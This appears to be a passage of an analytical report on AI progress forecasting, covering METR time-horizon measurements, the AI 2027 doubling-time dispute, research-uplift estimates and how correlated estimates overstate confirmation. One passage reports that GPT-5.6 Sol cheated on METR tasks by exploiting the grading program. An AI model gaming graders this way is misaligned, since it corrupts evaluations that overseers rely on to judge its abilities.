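A systematic error in the estimated task lengths could matter more. Thomas Kwa, in a list of limitations for METR (2026), credits this concern to his colleague Tom Cunningham. If the long tasks take people half as long as METR thinks, the newest models' horizons should be half as long, which removes one doubling from the trend. The 89-day doubling time would become about 101 days, but the 196-day figure would only rise to about 213, because it covers almost seven years and nearly 13 doublings. The recent fit is more relevant to a forecast for next year, but it is also much easier to distort.

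### Five horizons for one model

Barry also recalculated Opus 4.6's horizon in other ways that he considered reasonable, or at least informative:

| Analysis | 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| METR's standard method, after the correction | 11 h 59 min |
| Failures on tasks under 15 minutes changed to successes | about 9 h |
| Adjusted for noise in task lengths | 7 h 38 min |
| Only tasks that METR has kept private | 7 h 11 min |
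| Private tasks only, adjusted for noise | 5 h 20 min |

The second row is odd because the model's horizon gets shorter when its record improves. Under METR's curve, a strong model should almost never fail a very easy task. A few such failures make the fitted curve shallower, which moves its 50% point to a longer task length, so the horizon is shorter without them.

Keeping only the private tasks removes about 15% of the suite, including all five tasks from RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research problems. Opus 4.6 did especially well on these problems. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained the model on any of the public tasks. Barry found no sign that the model had memorised the RE-Bench tasks and thought the drop mostly showed how much a few tasks can change the result.

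The shortest horizon in the table is 1.2 doublings below the longest. Using the shortest instead of the longest would delay a forecast date by about eight months at 207 days per doubling, or three and a half months at 89. That is less than the difference the two growth rates make to the one-month forecast, but the spread in horizons is far too large to rank two models whose horizons differ by 20%. Kwa similarly wrote that he had no idea whether Opus 4.5's true horizon was 3.5 or 6.5 hours. Its published horizon was 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to more than 20 hours.

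Kwa defends the long-run growth rate because the horizons in that series range from seconds to hours, so errors of a factor of two hardly affect the slope. He is more cautious about other kinds of work. METR found similar horizons for mathematics, but horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that involve operating a computer by looking at the screen. If those horizons also doubled every 207 days, they would reach any given length three to four years later than the software horizons.

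### How forecasters reuse the doubling time

METR supplied 52 of the 71 quantitative results in Costa's audit, so a forecaster who wants a long record of AI agents' abilities has few other sources. In their review for RAND, Sarma and colleagues suggest time horizons as one of several indicators to track in case AI advances quickly. A doubling time of seven months fairly summarizes the whole series since 2019, but it leaves out the faster doubling time fitted to recent models.

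An undated course page called *AI Doubling Rate* extends the same figure to 2030. Its projection starts at a horizon of 5 hours in November 2025 and reaches 10 hours in June 2026 and 160 hours in October 2028. Opus 4.6 had already passed the June value by February, even after METR's correction. Another site has a copy of *AI Doubling Rate*, so a search can return two pages that rest on a single calculation.

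An old value is less likely to mislead if the writer says which version it comes from. *The Ineliminable Anchor*, an October 2026 paper about human judgement in AI systems, gives a horizon of about 55 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, less than a tenth of Opus 4.6's. But the paper names the model and the Time Horizon 1.0 suite, so a reader can see that the value is for an older model on an older set of tasks.

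#### The dispute over AI 2027

The best-known forecast to use METR's trend is *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 by the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group. One of the two models behind its dates extended the time horizon until AI could do the work of the best human programmers. Part of the calculation assumed a constant doubling time. Another part, which strongly influenced the early dates, assumed that each doubling would take 10% less time than the last.

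If the first doubling takes time T, then n doublings take

T × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + ... + 0.9^(n−1)) = 10T × (1 − 0.9^n)

However large n is, the total can't exceed 10T. If T is 131 days, the horizon becomes infinite in about three years and seven months. The starting horizon and the required one make little difference to the date. Ten doublings take 6.5T and twenty take 8.8T, so a target a thousand times longer delays the date by only about ten months. With a constant doubling time of 131 days, the delay would be more than three and a half years.

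In June 2025, a blogger who writes as titotal published a long critique centred on this curve. Titotal pointed out that the curve produces early dates almost regardless of the measured horizon, and argued that it had little empirical support and fitted METR's past data poorly. Titotal also noticed that a graph the group had used to publicise the forecast did not come from the model.

The forecasters accepted some of the criticisms and revised parts of the model and its documentation, but they defended the accelerating curve. They argued mainly that an AI able to do anything a person can do would have no finite time horizon, so growth has to become faster than exponential at some point before such an AI exists. They also argued that going from one-month to two-month tasks may require fewer new skills than going from one-day to two-day tasks.

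Kwa agrees that there is a good argument that growth will eventually accelerate, but the argument doesn't establish that each doubling takes 10% less time rather than 3%, or that the acceleration has already begun. METR compared different curves on models released up to March 2025 and found that a constant doubling time fitted much better than a curve that reaches infinity on a fixed date. The faster growth since 2024 gives the forecasters some support, although a single change from a slow rate to a faster one would look similar over so short a period. The 10% is an assumption, and the early dates depended on it more than on METR's measurements.

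The group has since built a new model with a parameter for how much harder or easier each successive doubling becomes. Kwa notes that changing this parameter alone can move the first "Automated Coder", the model's term for an AI that could take over programming, from 2028 to 2050. In an April 2026 update, the group put the current doubling time at 4 to 4.5 months, close to METR's 131 days. Measuring the current rate better narrows the forecast only a little if the assumption about later rates can still shift it by 22 years.

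### Equal multipliers and unequal steps

Extending a line of doublings also assumes that each doubling is a similar step in difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian tested this with METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 models. They estimated each task's difficulty for AI based on which models succeeded at it, then compared that with how long the task takes people. Overall, tasks that take people longer are harder for models, but those that take people between 2 and 30 minutes are all about equally hard.

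A model can therefore go from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one with a fairly small improvement, but it needs a much larger one to go from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Both tenfold increases look the same on METR's chart. GPT-4's horizon was about 4 minutes, so the fits that start in 2023 include models that improved through this easier range. Nguyen and Fithian's curve predicted held-out results better than METR's, most clearly for models with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes.

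They do not dispute that the measured horizons have grown exponentially. They also calculated a general ability score for each model without using human task times, and after rescaling, the scores were almost identical to METR's horizons. METR's chart may therefore be a good record of progress in software ability even where the hours on its axis are misleading. It would then be more useful for comparing models than for predicting when AI will complete a month-long project.

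#### Reliability and the risk of failure

Many jobs require a success rate far above 50%, and a 50% horizon is of little use for judging whether a model can do them. If a model with a 50% horizon of 12 hours has the same risk of failing for each minute a task would take a human, as Ord suggested in 2025, it would complete tasks of about 10 minutes with 99% reliability. Under METR's curve with β at 0.6, it would reach 99% only on tasks of about 20 seconds. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons, and Kwa estimates that measuring them would take about 300 very different tasks in each range of lengths.

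Some later analyses, including one by Ord himself, concluded that the risk of failure falls as a task goes on. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) shows that time-horizon curves can't support this conclusion, because differences between tasks can produce the same pattern. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of failing in each hour of an easy task and a 90% chance in each hour of a hard one, and half the tasks of every length are easy. It completes 50% of one-hour tasks and 41% of two-hour tasks. The second hour seems much safer than the first, even though the risk within each task never changes, because most of the two-hour tasks the model completes are easy.

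Repeated attempts at the same task contain more information because they show how often a model succeeds on one attempt and fails on another. Zhao used them to estimate whether the risk rises or falls, under assumptions that METR's data can't verify. No model showed clear evidence of falling risk. On the new suite, nine of the ten best models seemed to have rising risk when Zhao included all tasks, but none did when Zhao kept only tasks with measured human times. The estimated task lengths may therefore affect conclusions about how models fail, as well as the horizons.

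### Beyond the longest task

METR's suite has no tasks longer than 30 hours and few that the best models fail. To find where a model's success rate falls to 50%, METR needs enough tasks on both sides of that point. Once a model completes most of the long tasks, the fitted curve extends into a range with no data, and the point where it crosses 50% depends on the curve's assumed shape. In a progress report covering February 2026, METR (2026) called even the enlarged suite "nearly saturated". In May it added the warning about values above 16 hours to its results page.

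In June 2026, METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and got a 50% horizon of 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR counted attempts in which the model cheated. Cheating means getting a passing score without doing the task as intended, for instance by exploiting the grading program. METR said none of the three results was robust. The highest is at least 24 times the lowest, a gap of 4.6 doublings, or about two and a half years of progress at a doubling time of 207 days. The two higher values are also far longer than any task in the suite.

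Policymakers might want to know about this range. Sarma and colleagues suggest that governments should reconsider their longer timelines if AI systems become able to complete multiweek software projects on their own. METR's current tasks can't show when that happens. A forecaster can still get a date by doubling 16 hours every few months, but this assumes that growth continues at a rate METR can no longer check with these tasks.

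Longer tasks would help, but they take a lot of work to create and time. Timing a 167-hour task once takes a skilled person a month, and METR usually wants several successful attempts. Nguyen and Fithian add that longer tasks may not follow the same pattern as current ones. Difficulty might level off again over some range, as it does between 2 and 30 minutes, or it might rise more steeply. The doubling time measured on tasks of up to 30 hours would then be wrong for the months-long projects that forecasters care about, even if METR had measured it perfectly.

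## Reports treated as measurements: how much AI speeds up research

A steady time-horizon trend leaves out a possible feedback loop. If AI systems help researchers improve AI, progress speeds up, and the better systems that result help even more. A forecast that includes this loop needs a number for how much AI already speeds up the work, which forecasters call "uplift". With an uplift of 2x, people get twice as much done in the same time as they would without AI. Uplift is hard to measure because it compares the work people did with the work they would have done without AI.

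In its update for the second quarter of 2026, AI Futures, the group behind *AI 2027*, made the uplift of programmers at AI companies its preferred way to date the Automated Coder. It had previously used time horizons, but nobody knows what time horizon an AI needs before it can replace a company's programmers. The simple version of the new method assumes that uplift minus 1, the part that AI adds, doubles at a steady rate:

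months = d × log2((U − 1) / (u − 1))

Here u is today's uplift, U is the uplift an Automated Coder would give, and d is the doubling time in months. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the group's forecasters, chose 2x for u, 20x for U and 5 months for d, which gives 5 × log2(19), or about 21 months.

The target matters fairly little, since using the 32x from the group's full model would add less than four months. Today's uplift matters more, and much of the evidence for it is what employees believe about their own work.

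METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) also needs a starting value. It assumes that AI could already do between 25% and 50% of AI research tasks in January 2026, and that those tasks then take people no time. If AI does half the tasks, people finish in half the time, so the assumed range means research goes 1.33x to 2x as fast. Thomas Kwa, who built the model, calls its inputs "basically educated guesses" drawn from other forecasting models and from asking around. His date depends less on the starting value than on how quickly better AI leads to more automation and how fast further software improvements get harder to find.

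### Four quantities that people swap

Anthropic, the developer of Claude, has published figures for four quantities that are easily confused. The statement about overall pace comes from its April 2026 documentation for Claude Mythos Preview, which Kwa (2026) quotes. The other figures come from *When AI builds itself*, which Anthropic published in June.

| Quantity | Figure | Basis |
|---|---|---|
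| Share of newly merged code that Claude wrote | More than 80% in May 2026 | Company's count |
| Lines of code merged per engineer per day | 8x the 2024 level in the second quarter of 2026 | Company's count |
| Output per researcher | About 4x what it would be without AI, in March 2026 | Median answer in a poll of 130 staff |
| Overall pace of AI progress | "Well short of" a sustained doubling due to AI | Unpublished method |

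If Claude writes four-fifths of the code, that does not necessarily mean engineers work five times as fast. They still have to decide what to build and check what Claude wrote, and some of the code would not exist if a person had to type it. The Decoder's headline about Anthropic's announcement also gave a different figure for the share, over 90%.

Anthropic gives two baselines for its 8x figure, comparing current output with 2021–2025 in the introduction and with 2024 in a later passage. Output per engineer was flat until the end of 2024 and rose during 2025, so the two comparisons should not give the same multiple. Anthropic also warns that 8x is "almost certainly an overstatement" of the real productivity gain, because it counts lines of code regardless of quality.

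Some of Anthropic's other figures come from Claude models grading Claude's work. In May, a Claude judge found that Claude succeeded in 76% of sessions on the most open-ended tasks. In another test, a Claude judge preferred Mythos Preview's next step to the human researcher's in 64% of cases. Anthropic states clearly that it deliberately picked 129 moments when the researcher was about to take a detour, so the 64% should not be quoted as Claude's general record against researchers.

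### Developers who felt faster and were slower

METR has tested whether people can judge how much AI speeds them up. For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 developers to work on large open-source projects that they had contributed to for five years on average. The developers listed real tasks from these projects and predicted how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether they could use AI on each task. They completed 246 tasks, which took about two hours each. When they used AI, they mostly worked in the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

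Before starting, the developers predicted that AI would reduce their working time by 24%. Afterwards, they believed it had saved them 20%. Tasks actually took 19% longer with AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39% longer. Experts in economics and machine learning predicted average reductions of 39% and 38%, which were even less accurate than the developers' predictions.

The developers' predictions for individual tasks had a correlation of about 0.6 with the actual times, both with and without AI, so they could usually tell a long task from a short one. But they misjudged the difference AI made, which is what people estimate in surveys about uplift.

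The trial also relies on a kind of self-report, because developers logged their own hours. But logging hours is much easier than imagining how long the same task would have taken under other conditions, and Becker and colleagues had screen recordings for many tasks. On raw averages, tasks took 34% longer with AI. The 19% figure adjusts for the tasks assigned to AI happening to be slightly harder, judging by the developers' own predictions.

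Counting lines of code would have suggested that AI sped developers up. Relative to the predicted length of the task, they wrote 47% more lines when they could use AI, even though they took longer to finish. Earlier field studies found increases of 14% to 51% in lines of code, code submissions or similar counts. Becker and colleagues point out that such counts can rise without any gain in productivity if AI writes wordier code or people split the same work into smaller pieces.

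The result applies to developers who knew their code extremely well and used the tools of early 2025. Becker and colleagues say that AI might speed up work on small new projects or unfamiliar code considerably, and that better models might help even these developers. A forecaster can't take 19% as a measurement of AI's effect at Anthropic in 2026. But the trial does show that people can sincerely report that AI sped them up when it slowed them down.

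### A follow-up that lost its comparison group

METR (2026) started a second trial in August 2025 with 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial, and more than 800 tasks. The returning developers took 18% less time with AI, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. The new recruits took 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include zero, so AI may have made no difference in either group.

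METR has little confidence in these numbers because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, though this may also have been because METR had cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI, and one finished none of the tasks for which AI was forbidden. Participants who ran several AI agents at once also found it hard to say how long any one task had taken.

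The missing tasks are probably the ones where AI helps most, so METR thinks the true gain is larger than the trial found. It also thinks AI probably speeds developers up more than it did in early 2025, but calls its data "only very weak evidence" for the size of that increase. The developers' reluctance is evidence that they value AI, but not necessarily that it saves them much time. In the first trial, some developers said working with AI took less effort, which could make it attractive even when it is slower.

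AI Futures converts the two results to uplifts of 1.04x and 1.2x, and Kokotajlo treats 1.04x as "something like a lower bound". But 1.04x is the middle of METR's estimate for the new recruits, and the interval around it includes a slowdown. The next table shows how many months AI Futures' formula gives for reaching 20x from different starting values.

| Uplift today | Basis | Doubling every 5 months | Doubling every 3.5 months |
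|---|---|---|---|
| 1.04x | METR's new recruits | 44 | 31 |
| 1.2x | METR's returning developers | 33 | 23 |
| 2x | Kokotajlo's estimate | 21 | 15 |
| 4x | Anthropic's staff poll | 13 | 9 |

The first two starting values are close, but at the slower rate they give dates about a year apart, because 0.2 is five times 0.04. At an uplift of exactly 1x, there is nothing to double, so the formula gives no date. The method is therefore most sensitive to the starting value when uplift is small. A trial would have to be extremely precise to help in that range, and METR's confidence intervals are far too wide.

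### From eight times the code to less than twice the pace

Researchers also read, think and wait for experiments, so eight times as much code does not mean eight times as much research. Kwa estimated what it might mean using a standard economic formula:

researcher output = M^β

M is the increase in code, and β is the share of time researchers spent coding before AI. If M is 8 and β is 0.5, each researcher produces 2.83 times as much. Kwa then applies a rule from the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt, in which the pace of research grows with the 0.55 power of researchers' output because progress also depends on compute. With compute unchanged, research moves 2.83^0.55, or 1.77, times as fast. Anthropic's claims of 8x the code and less than a doubling in pace can therefore both be true.

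This estimate relies on assumptions at each step. Kwa notes that others at METR disagree with him, and that Claude checked the mathematics but no second person did. He chose 0.5 for β because it was roughly the median of the values people told him were reasonable. With 0.3, the pace would be 1.4x, and with 0.7 it would be 2.2x. Nobody outside Anthropic can tell from the published figures whether the pace is above or below 2x, though the company could get a better value for β by asking how its researchers used to spend their time.

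Kwa also checked whether the result depends on how well extra code can make up for a shortage of other work. If it can't at all, researchers who spent half their time coding could use at most twice as much code, because even if coding took no time, they could only do twice as much of everything else. An eightfold increase in code rules out that extreme, provided that researchers only produce code that is worth their time. Over a wide range of less extreme cases, the estimate stays within about 3% of 2.83x.

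That condition is doubtful. Kwa describes colleagues using AI to redo a project's entire statistical analysis for a single check, something they would never have done by hand. Anthropic reports that Claude made more than 800 fixes in April, which the engineer in charge estimated would have taken a person four years. The company presents the fixes as work that would not have happened otherwise, so the four years were not time saved.

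AI may also use more lines of code for the same job. Among ten developers in METR's first trial, code was somewhere between 1.22 and 2.57 times as long when they could use AI. Dividing by Kwa's rough central value of 1.83 would reduce Anthropic's 8x to 4.4x. The same two formulas then give about 2.1x for researcher output and 1.5x for the pace of research. After weighing such problems, Kwa's best guess for researcher output is about 2.5x.

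### What staff reports can support

The best argument for using self-reports is that employees see things outsiders can't, including abandoned experiments, internal models and work that never becomes code. AI Futures accepts that Anthropic's staff probably overestimate their uplift, but argues that the growth in their answers is still informative unless the bias has grown too. The group cites survey estimates of 1.25x in September 2025 and 4x about seven months later. By those estimates, uplift minus 1 rose from 0.25 to 3, which is 3.6 doublings, or about one every two months.

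Even a constant bias would change the doubling time of uplift minus 1. If staff always overstated their speed by 10%, the true values would be about 1.14x and 3.64x, and uplift minus 1 would have doubled 4.3 times. In METR's first trial, developers believed they had saved 20% of their time, which corresponds to an uplift of 1.25x, the same as Anthropic's September figure. Their measured uplift was 0.84x. If Anthropic's staff had been wrong by the same proportion both times, their uplift would have gone from 0.84x to 2.7x, and uplift minus 1 would have no doubling time because it would have started below zero. Speed itself would still have grown by a factor of 3.2 (4 divided by 1.25), whatever the constant proportional error.

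The two surveys also differed. According to a footnote by AI Futures, the September figure is a median among people selected as top users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, while the 4x is a geometric mean. Heavy users probably benefit more than their colleagues, so the actual rise could have been steeper. AI Futures also labels the 4x "coding uplift", but Anthropic describes a 4x, apparently from the same poll, as the median answer to a question about researchers' output on their projects, not their coding speed. Anthropic expected the true gain to be somewhat lower.

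AI Futures lengthened the two-month doubling time to about 3.5 months because Mythos Preview was unusually capable for its release date. Kokotajlo then chose 5 months, partly out of respect for colleagues who felt that growth was slower. These adjustments are reasonable, and the group explains them, but they make the 5-month figure an estimate based on people's opinions about other people's opinions.

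Better data would have to come mostly from the companies. Sarma and colleagues recommend that companies develop standardised ways to track how much of their research AI automates, because outsiders' estimates from indirect signals would be far less reliable. They also suggest that governments rethink longer timelines if AI substantially automates more than 50% of AI research. The top of the range that METR assumed for January 2026 was already 50%. Until companies agree on what to count, two analysts could study the same laboratory and disagree about whether it has passed 50%.

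## When agreement between estimates is not independent confirmation

When forecasts disagree, readers know that at least one is wrong. Agreement is more reassuring, often rightly, because teams that measure a quantity well will get results close to the truth and therefore close to each other.

Estimates can agree because teams reached similar results independently, because later researchers adjusted their work towards the first published value, or because everyone took the number from the same source. For example, the two matching calculations of GPT-4's training compute both depend on one leak. A chart of the results can look the same in all three cases. To tell them apart, a reader has to know what each team had seen before it published and which inputs it borrowed.

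### Physicists who found what they expected

Physics is a good place to look for this problem because later work has settled the values of many constants. Physicists usually report a measurement with an error of one standard deviation. If the reported errors are right, about two-thirds of measurements should fall within one reported error of the true value, and about 95% within two.

*Assessing uncertainty in physical constants* (1986) found that the errors stated for historical measurements and recommended values of the fundamental constants were consistently too small. Henrion and Fischhoff compared this with the overconfidence that psychologists find in the laboratory, where people's ranges that should miss the truth 2% of the time miss it 20% to 40% of the time.

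A team can understate its error by overlooking a fault in its own equipment, without knowing anyone else's result, so understated errors don't prove that physicists influenced one another. Jeng's *A selected history of expectation bias in physics* describes more direct evidence. Independent measurements should scatter around the true value, but on Henrion and Fischhoff's graph of the speed of light, the measurements twice cluster around one value for years and then jump to another, often by many times the stated error.

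In 1915, Albert Einstein and Wander de Haas measured the electron's g-factor, which relates its magnetism to its rotation. Their model predicted 1, and they got 1.02 ± 0.10. The correct value is about 2. Samuel Barnett, working independently, had found 2.0 and 2.3. After he heard about their result, he repeated his experiments and reported a value between 1.1 and 1.4. Anyone who read only his later report would have thought the two groups roughly agreed.

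Results can even agree too closely. Laboratories compared the ohm as physics defines it with the ohm that the US National Bureau of Standards maintained, and everyone knew that the ratio should be 1. Given the stated errors, the results had only a 1 in 200 chance of bunching so tightly around 1. The physicists may have looked harder for mistakes when the answer was not 1. This is more likely than their having overstated their errors, because they had understated them for every other constant that Henrion and Fischhoff checked in this way.

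A *blind analysis* guards against this. William Fairbank's group measured charges of −0.343, 0.001 and 0.328, and seemed to have found particles with a third of an electron's charge, which would have been free quarks. They then added a random number, unknown to them, to the raw data and subtracted it only after finishing the calculations. This time they got 0.189 and 0.253, which fit no major theory. A forecaster could do something similar by fixing every input before calculating the date.

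### Feynman's story about the electron

Richard Feynman told a well-known story about this kind of bias. Robert Millikan measured the electron's charge with falling oil drops and got a value slightly too low because he had the wrong figure for the viscosity of air. Feynman said that later published values rose little by little until they reached the right one. In his account, physicists looked hard for mistakes when their result was far above Millikan's, and less hard when it was close.

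Feynman gave no source. SciPython's *Measurements of the electron charge over time* (2021) lists the published values its author could find. The table below includes eight of them, in units of 10^−19 coulombs. The modern value is 1.602177.

| Year | Work | Value | Stated error | Distance from modern value, in stated errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1913 | Millikan, oil drops | 1.5920 | 0.0030 | 3.4 |
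| 1928 | Wadlund, X-rays | 1.5924 | 0.0023 | 4.3 |
| 1929 | Bäcklin, X-rays | 1.5988 | 0.0048 | 0.7 |
| 1931 | Bearden, X-rays | 1.6031 | 0.0010 | 0.9 |
| 1935 | Bearden, X-rays | 1.6023 | 0.00017 | 0.7 |
| 1936 | Bäcklin and Flemberg, oil drops | 1.5850 | 0.0027 | 6.4 |
| 1936 | Kellström, viscosity of air | 1.6071 | 0.0037 | 1.3 |
| 1951 | DuMond and Cohen, review | 1.60185 | 0.000023 | 14 |

The measured values of the electron's charge stay near Millikan's until 1928, rise to about the modern value within three years as physicists start using X-rays, and then go both up and down, rather than climbing slowly towards the right answer. Wadlund's result is the best candidate for the effect that Feynman described, because it came from a different method but almost matched Millikan's value.

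DavePhD, a contributor to the question-and-answer site Skeptics Stack Exchange, rejects Feynman's account and quotes a 1935 survey. According to the survey, physicists generally accepted Millikan's value as accurate to within 1 part in 1,000 until about 1929. By 1935 they were openly discussing two rival values that differed by more than 7 parts in 1,000, so Millikan's authority didn't hold back the new method for long.

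Feynman may still have been right about physicists' habits, because published values can't show how hard anyone looked for mistakes. Jeng reports that Millikan himself left a few drops out of his results because their charges were too far from the value he believed was correct, although he wrote that his paper included every drop.

The story is still being repeated. *Generalized Universal Inference on Risk Minimizers* (2024), a statistics paper, quotes Feynman and then lists only three measurements made after Millikan's, by Wadlund, Bäcklin and Bearden, from 1928 to 1931. Those three happen to rise in steps, as the story says. The paper also gives Millikan's standard error as less than a quarter of the one in SciPython's list, perhaps because the smaller figure includes only the variation between drops. With that error, Millikan's result would be more than 14 standard errors from the modern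 value. Henrion and Fischhoff (2002), in the summary of a reprint of their article, give the distance as three standard errors.

SciPython's list supports Henrion and Fischhoff better than it supports Feynman. In 1937, the physicist Raymond Birge recommended a value of 1.60210 with a stated error of 0.00017, and the true value was within that range. The value recommended by 1951 was further from the truth, but its stated error was only about a seventh of Birge's.

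Millikan's mistake also shows that researchers can agree on a wrong value without influencing each other's judgement. Anyone who carefully repeated the oil-drop experiment with the same figure for the viscosity of air would have got the same wrong charge.

### Climate sensitivity: 1.5 to 4.5 °C

Climate sensitivity is how much the Earth would eventually warm if the amount of carbon dioxide in the air doubled. In 1979, an American scientific panel chaired by Jule Charney estimated it at 1.5 to 4.5 °C. The panel relied mainly on two climate models, which gave about 2 °C and about 4 °C. Syukuro Manabe, who built the model with the lower result, later recalled that Charney had simply allowed half a degree below that result and half a degree above the other.

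The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) gave the same range for climate sensitivity in its reports of 1990, 1995 and 2001. In a 1998 article, Jeroen van der Sluijs and colleagues investigated why the range had persisted. By then, scientists had built many new models, and the IPCC had lowered the central estimate from 3 °C to 2.5 °C. Scientists also disagreed about whether the range described the spread of model results or the probable values of climate sensitivity itself. The range stayed the same partly because the assessors saw no compelling reason to change it.

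The range of 1.5 to 4.5 °C was also useful to both climate modellers and government officials, and anyone changing it would have had to explain the change to both groups. Lahn's *Boundary Objects* cites the study as an analysis of a "particularly stable boundary object", meaning something that different groups can use even though they understand it differently.

According to Making Science Public (2013), the IPCC's 2007 report raised the lower end of the range to 2 °C and gave 3 °C as the most likely value. The 2013 report returned to the old range, and it gave no best estimate because different lines of evidence disagreed. *How scientists estimate 'climate sensitivity'* (Hausfather, 2018) found that the range was still wide, although many studies claimed to have narrowed it. In 2021, the IPCC narrowed it to 2.5 to 4 °C, which is within Charney's range.

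Charney's panel did well with very little evidence, and the range stayed wide partly for a good scientific reason, because the effect of clouds is hard to calculate. But if each assessment had worked out the range from scratch, the ends would probably have moved by a few tenths of a degree each time. Someone who counted every report that gave 1.5 to 4.5 °C as a separate confirmation would have been counting Charney's judgement several times. Similarly, the estimate of 3x a year for algorithmic progress might turn out to be about right, but the forecasts that use it still wouldn't be separate confirmations of it.

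### Information cascades

People can copy each other even when no one is biased. In 1992, the economists Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch described *information cascades*, in which each person sensibly follows the people before them, so the group learns almost nothing.

Suppose forecasters announce, one after another, whether they expect AI progress to be fast or slow. Both are equally likely at the start. Each forecaster has one piece of private evidence, which points to the right answer two-thirds of the time. They hear the earlier announcements but not the evidence behind them.

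- Ana's evidence points to fast, so she says "fast". The odds are now 2 to 1 in favour of fast.
- Ben's evidence also points to fast, so he says "fast", and the odds rise to 4 to 1. (If it had pointed to slow, the two pieces would have cancelled out. Assume that he would then have gone with his own.)
- Carla's evidence points to slow. It lowers the odds to 2 to 1, which still favours fast, so she says "fast" too.

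Nobody learns what Carla's evidence was, so everyone after her is in the same position and also says "fast", whatever their own evidence suggests. If ten forecasters agree, the odds are still only 4 to 1, because only Ana's and Ben's announcements contained any information. A reader who treated all ten announcements as independent would calculate odds of 2^10, or 1,024, to 1.

At odds of 4 to 1, one cascade in five settles on the wrong answer and stays wrong however many forecasters join. If 101 forecasters had each announced what their own evidence suggested, the majority would be wrong less than once in a thousand times. In the economists' version, a person whose evidence is evenly balanced tosses a coin, which lowers the odds of a correct cascade to 2.5 to 1.

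Cascades also break easily. Suppose somebody publishes one new result that points to slow and is no more reliable than Ana's evidence. The odds fall to 2 to 1. The next forecaster whose own evidence points to slow is then back at even odds and says "slow". A consensus that has lasted for years can therefore collapse after one modest finding, even if nobody overreacts.

AI forecasters' private evidence is less likely to be lost than Carla's, because they publish dates instead of choosing between two words, and many explain their reasoning at length. The model fits better when people pass on only the conclusion. It also applies when forecasters defer to each other, as Kokotajlo partly did when he chose a doubling time of 5 months. A reader who polled the group and counted Kokotajlo's answer as independent would count his colleagues' views twice.

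### Ten forecasts worth fewer than two

When estimates share a source, a simple formula shows how much they are worth together. The *effective number of sources* is the number of fully independent sources that would carry as much information as the dependent ones at hand:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

Here n is the number of estimates, and r is the correlation between their errors. The errors are unrelated if r is 0, and every estimate is wrong by the same amount if r is 1.

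The formula comes from the uncertainty of an average. If the error of each estimate has variance s² (the square of its standard deviation), then the average of m independent estimates has variance s²/m. The average of n estimates whose errors all have correlation r with each other has variance

s² × (1 + (n − 1)r) / n

Setting the two equal and solving for m gives the formula. Ten forecasts with r = 0.5 are equivalent to 10 / 5.5, or about 1.8, independent ones.

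| Correlation of errors, r | 3 estimates | 10 estimates | 100 estimates | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 10 | 100 | none |
| 0.1 | 2.5 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

If forecasts have a correlation of r, they are equivalent to at most 1/r independent forecasts, however many there are. Even with a correlation of 0.1, a hundred forecasts provide less information than ten independent ones.

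Suppose ten forecasters all use the same published growth rate, and its error shifts all their dates by the same amount, with a standard deviation of 5 years. Each forecaster's other choices add an independent error, also with a standard deviation of 5 years. Half the variance is shared, so the correlation r between any two forecasts' errors is 0.5. A single forecast has a standard error of √(25 + 25), or 7.1 years. Averaging all ten reduces only the independent part, so the average has a standard error of √(25 + 25/10), or 5.2 years, compared with 2.2 years if the ten forecasts' errors were independent.

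The shared error also doesn't show in the spread of the ten dates, because it shifts them all together. They differ from each other only by their separate errors of about 5 years. Someone who used that spread to calculate the standard error of the average would get 5/√10, or 1.6 years, which is less than a third of the real one.

For AI forecasts, r is a guess, because measuring it would require many forecasts whose outcomes are known, and nobody yet knows when artificial general intelligence will arrive. The formula also assumes that all the estimates are equally good and equally correlated. It is still useful for seeing how little a tenth forecast adds if its main input comes from the first nine.

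### What one audit found

Costa planned to build a forecast but ended up auditing the evidence available for one. He collected public records, up to 12 August 2026, on 27 closed systems and 35 open-weight ones, whose trained models anyone can download. He wanted to relate each system's training compute to its METR time horizon, but very few systems had figures for both.

| | Closed systems | Open-weight systems |
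|---|---|---|
| Total | 27 | 35 |
| With an estimate of training compute | 8 | 35 |
| With a METR 50% time horizon | 26 | 0 |
| With both | 7 | 0 |

Only seven of the 62 systems have the data needed to study how compute relates to time horizons. Costa points out that a line through seven points, even a smooth one, can't show whether compute, better algorithms, better data or a change in the tests produced the improvement. Forecasters also can't treat the 19 missing compute values as missing at random, because they depend on which companies disclose and when. If ten forecasters fitted the same seven points, they would get similar slopes, but their agreement would not be independent confirmation.

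Costa also counted where the quantitative evidence came from. Of his 71 records, mostly benchmark results plus a few field experiments and other estimates, 52 (73.2%) came from METR's Time Horizon 1.1. To calculate an effective number of sources, he squared each source's share of the records and added the squares, which gave 0.542. METR's share alone contributes 0.732², or 0.536. Dividing 1 by the sum gives 1.85, so the records are as concentrated as if they came from 1.85 equally large sources, although there were 16.

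Costa's index of 1.85 is close to the 1.8 for ten forecasts with r = 0.5 only by coincidence. The index measures how unevenly the records are divided among sources, not how closely their errors are related. If all 16 sources had contributed equally, the index would be 16, even if they had all copied their values from one database. Conversely, if METR's errors were unrelated from one model to the next, its 52 records would provide much more independent evidence than the index suggests. Those errors are probably related, though, because METR uses the same tasks and the same type of curve for every model.

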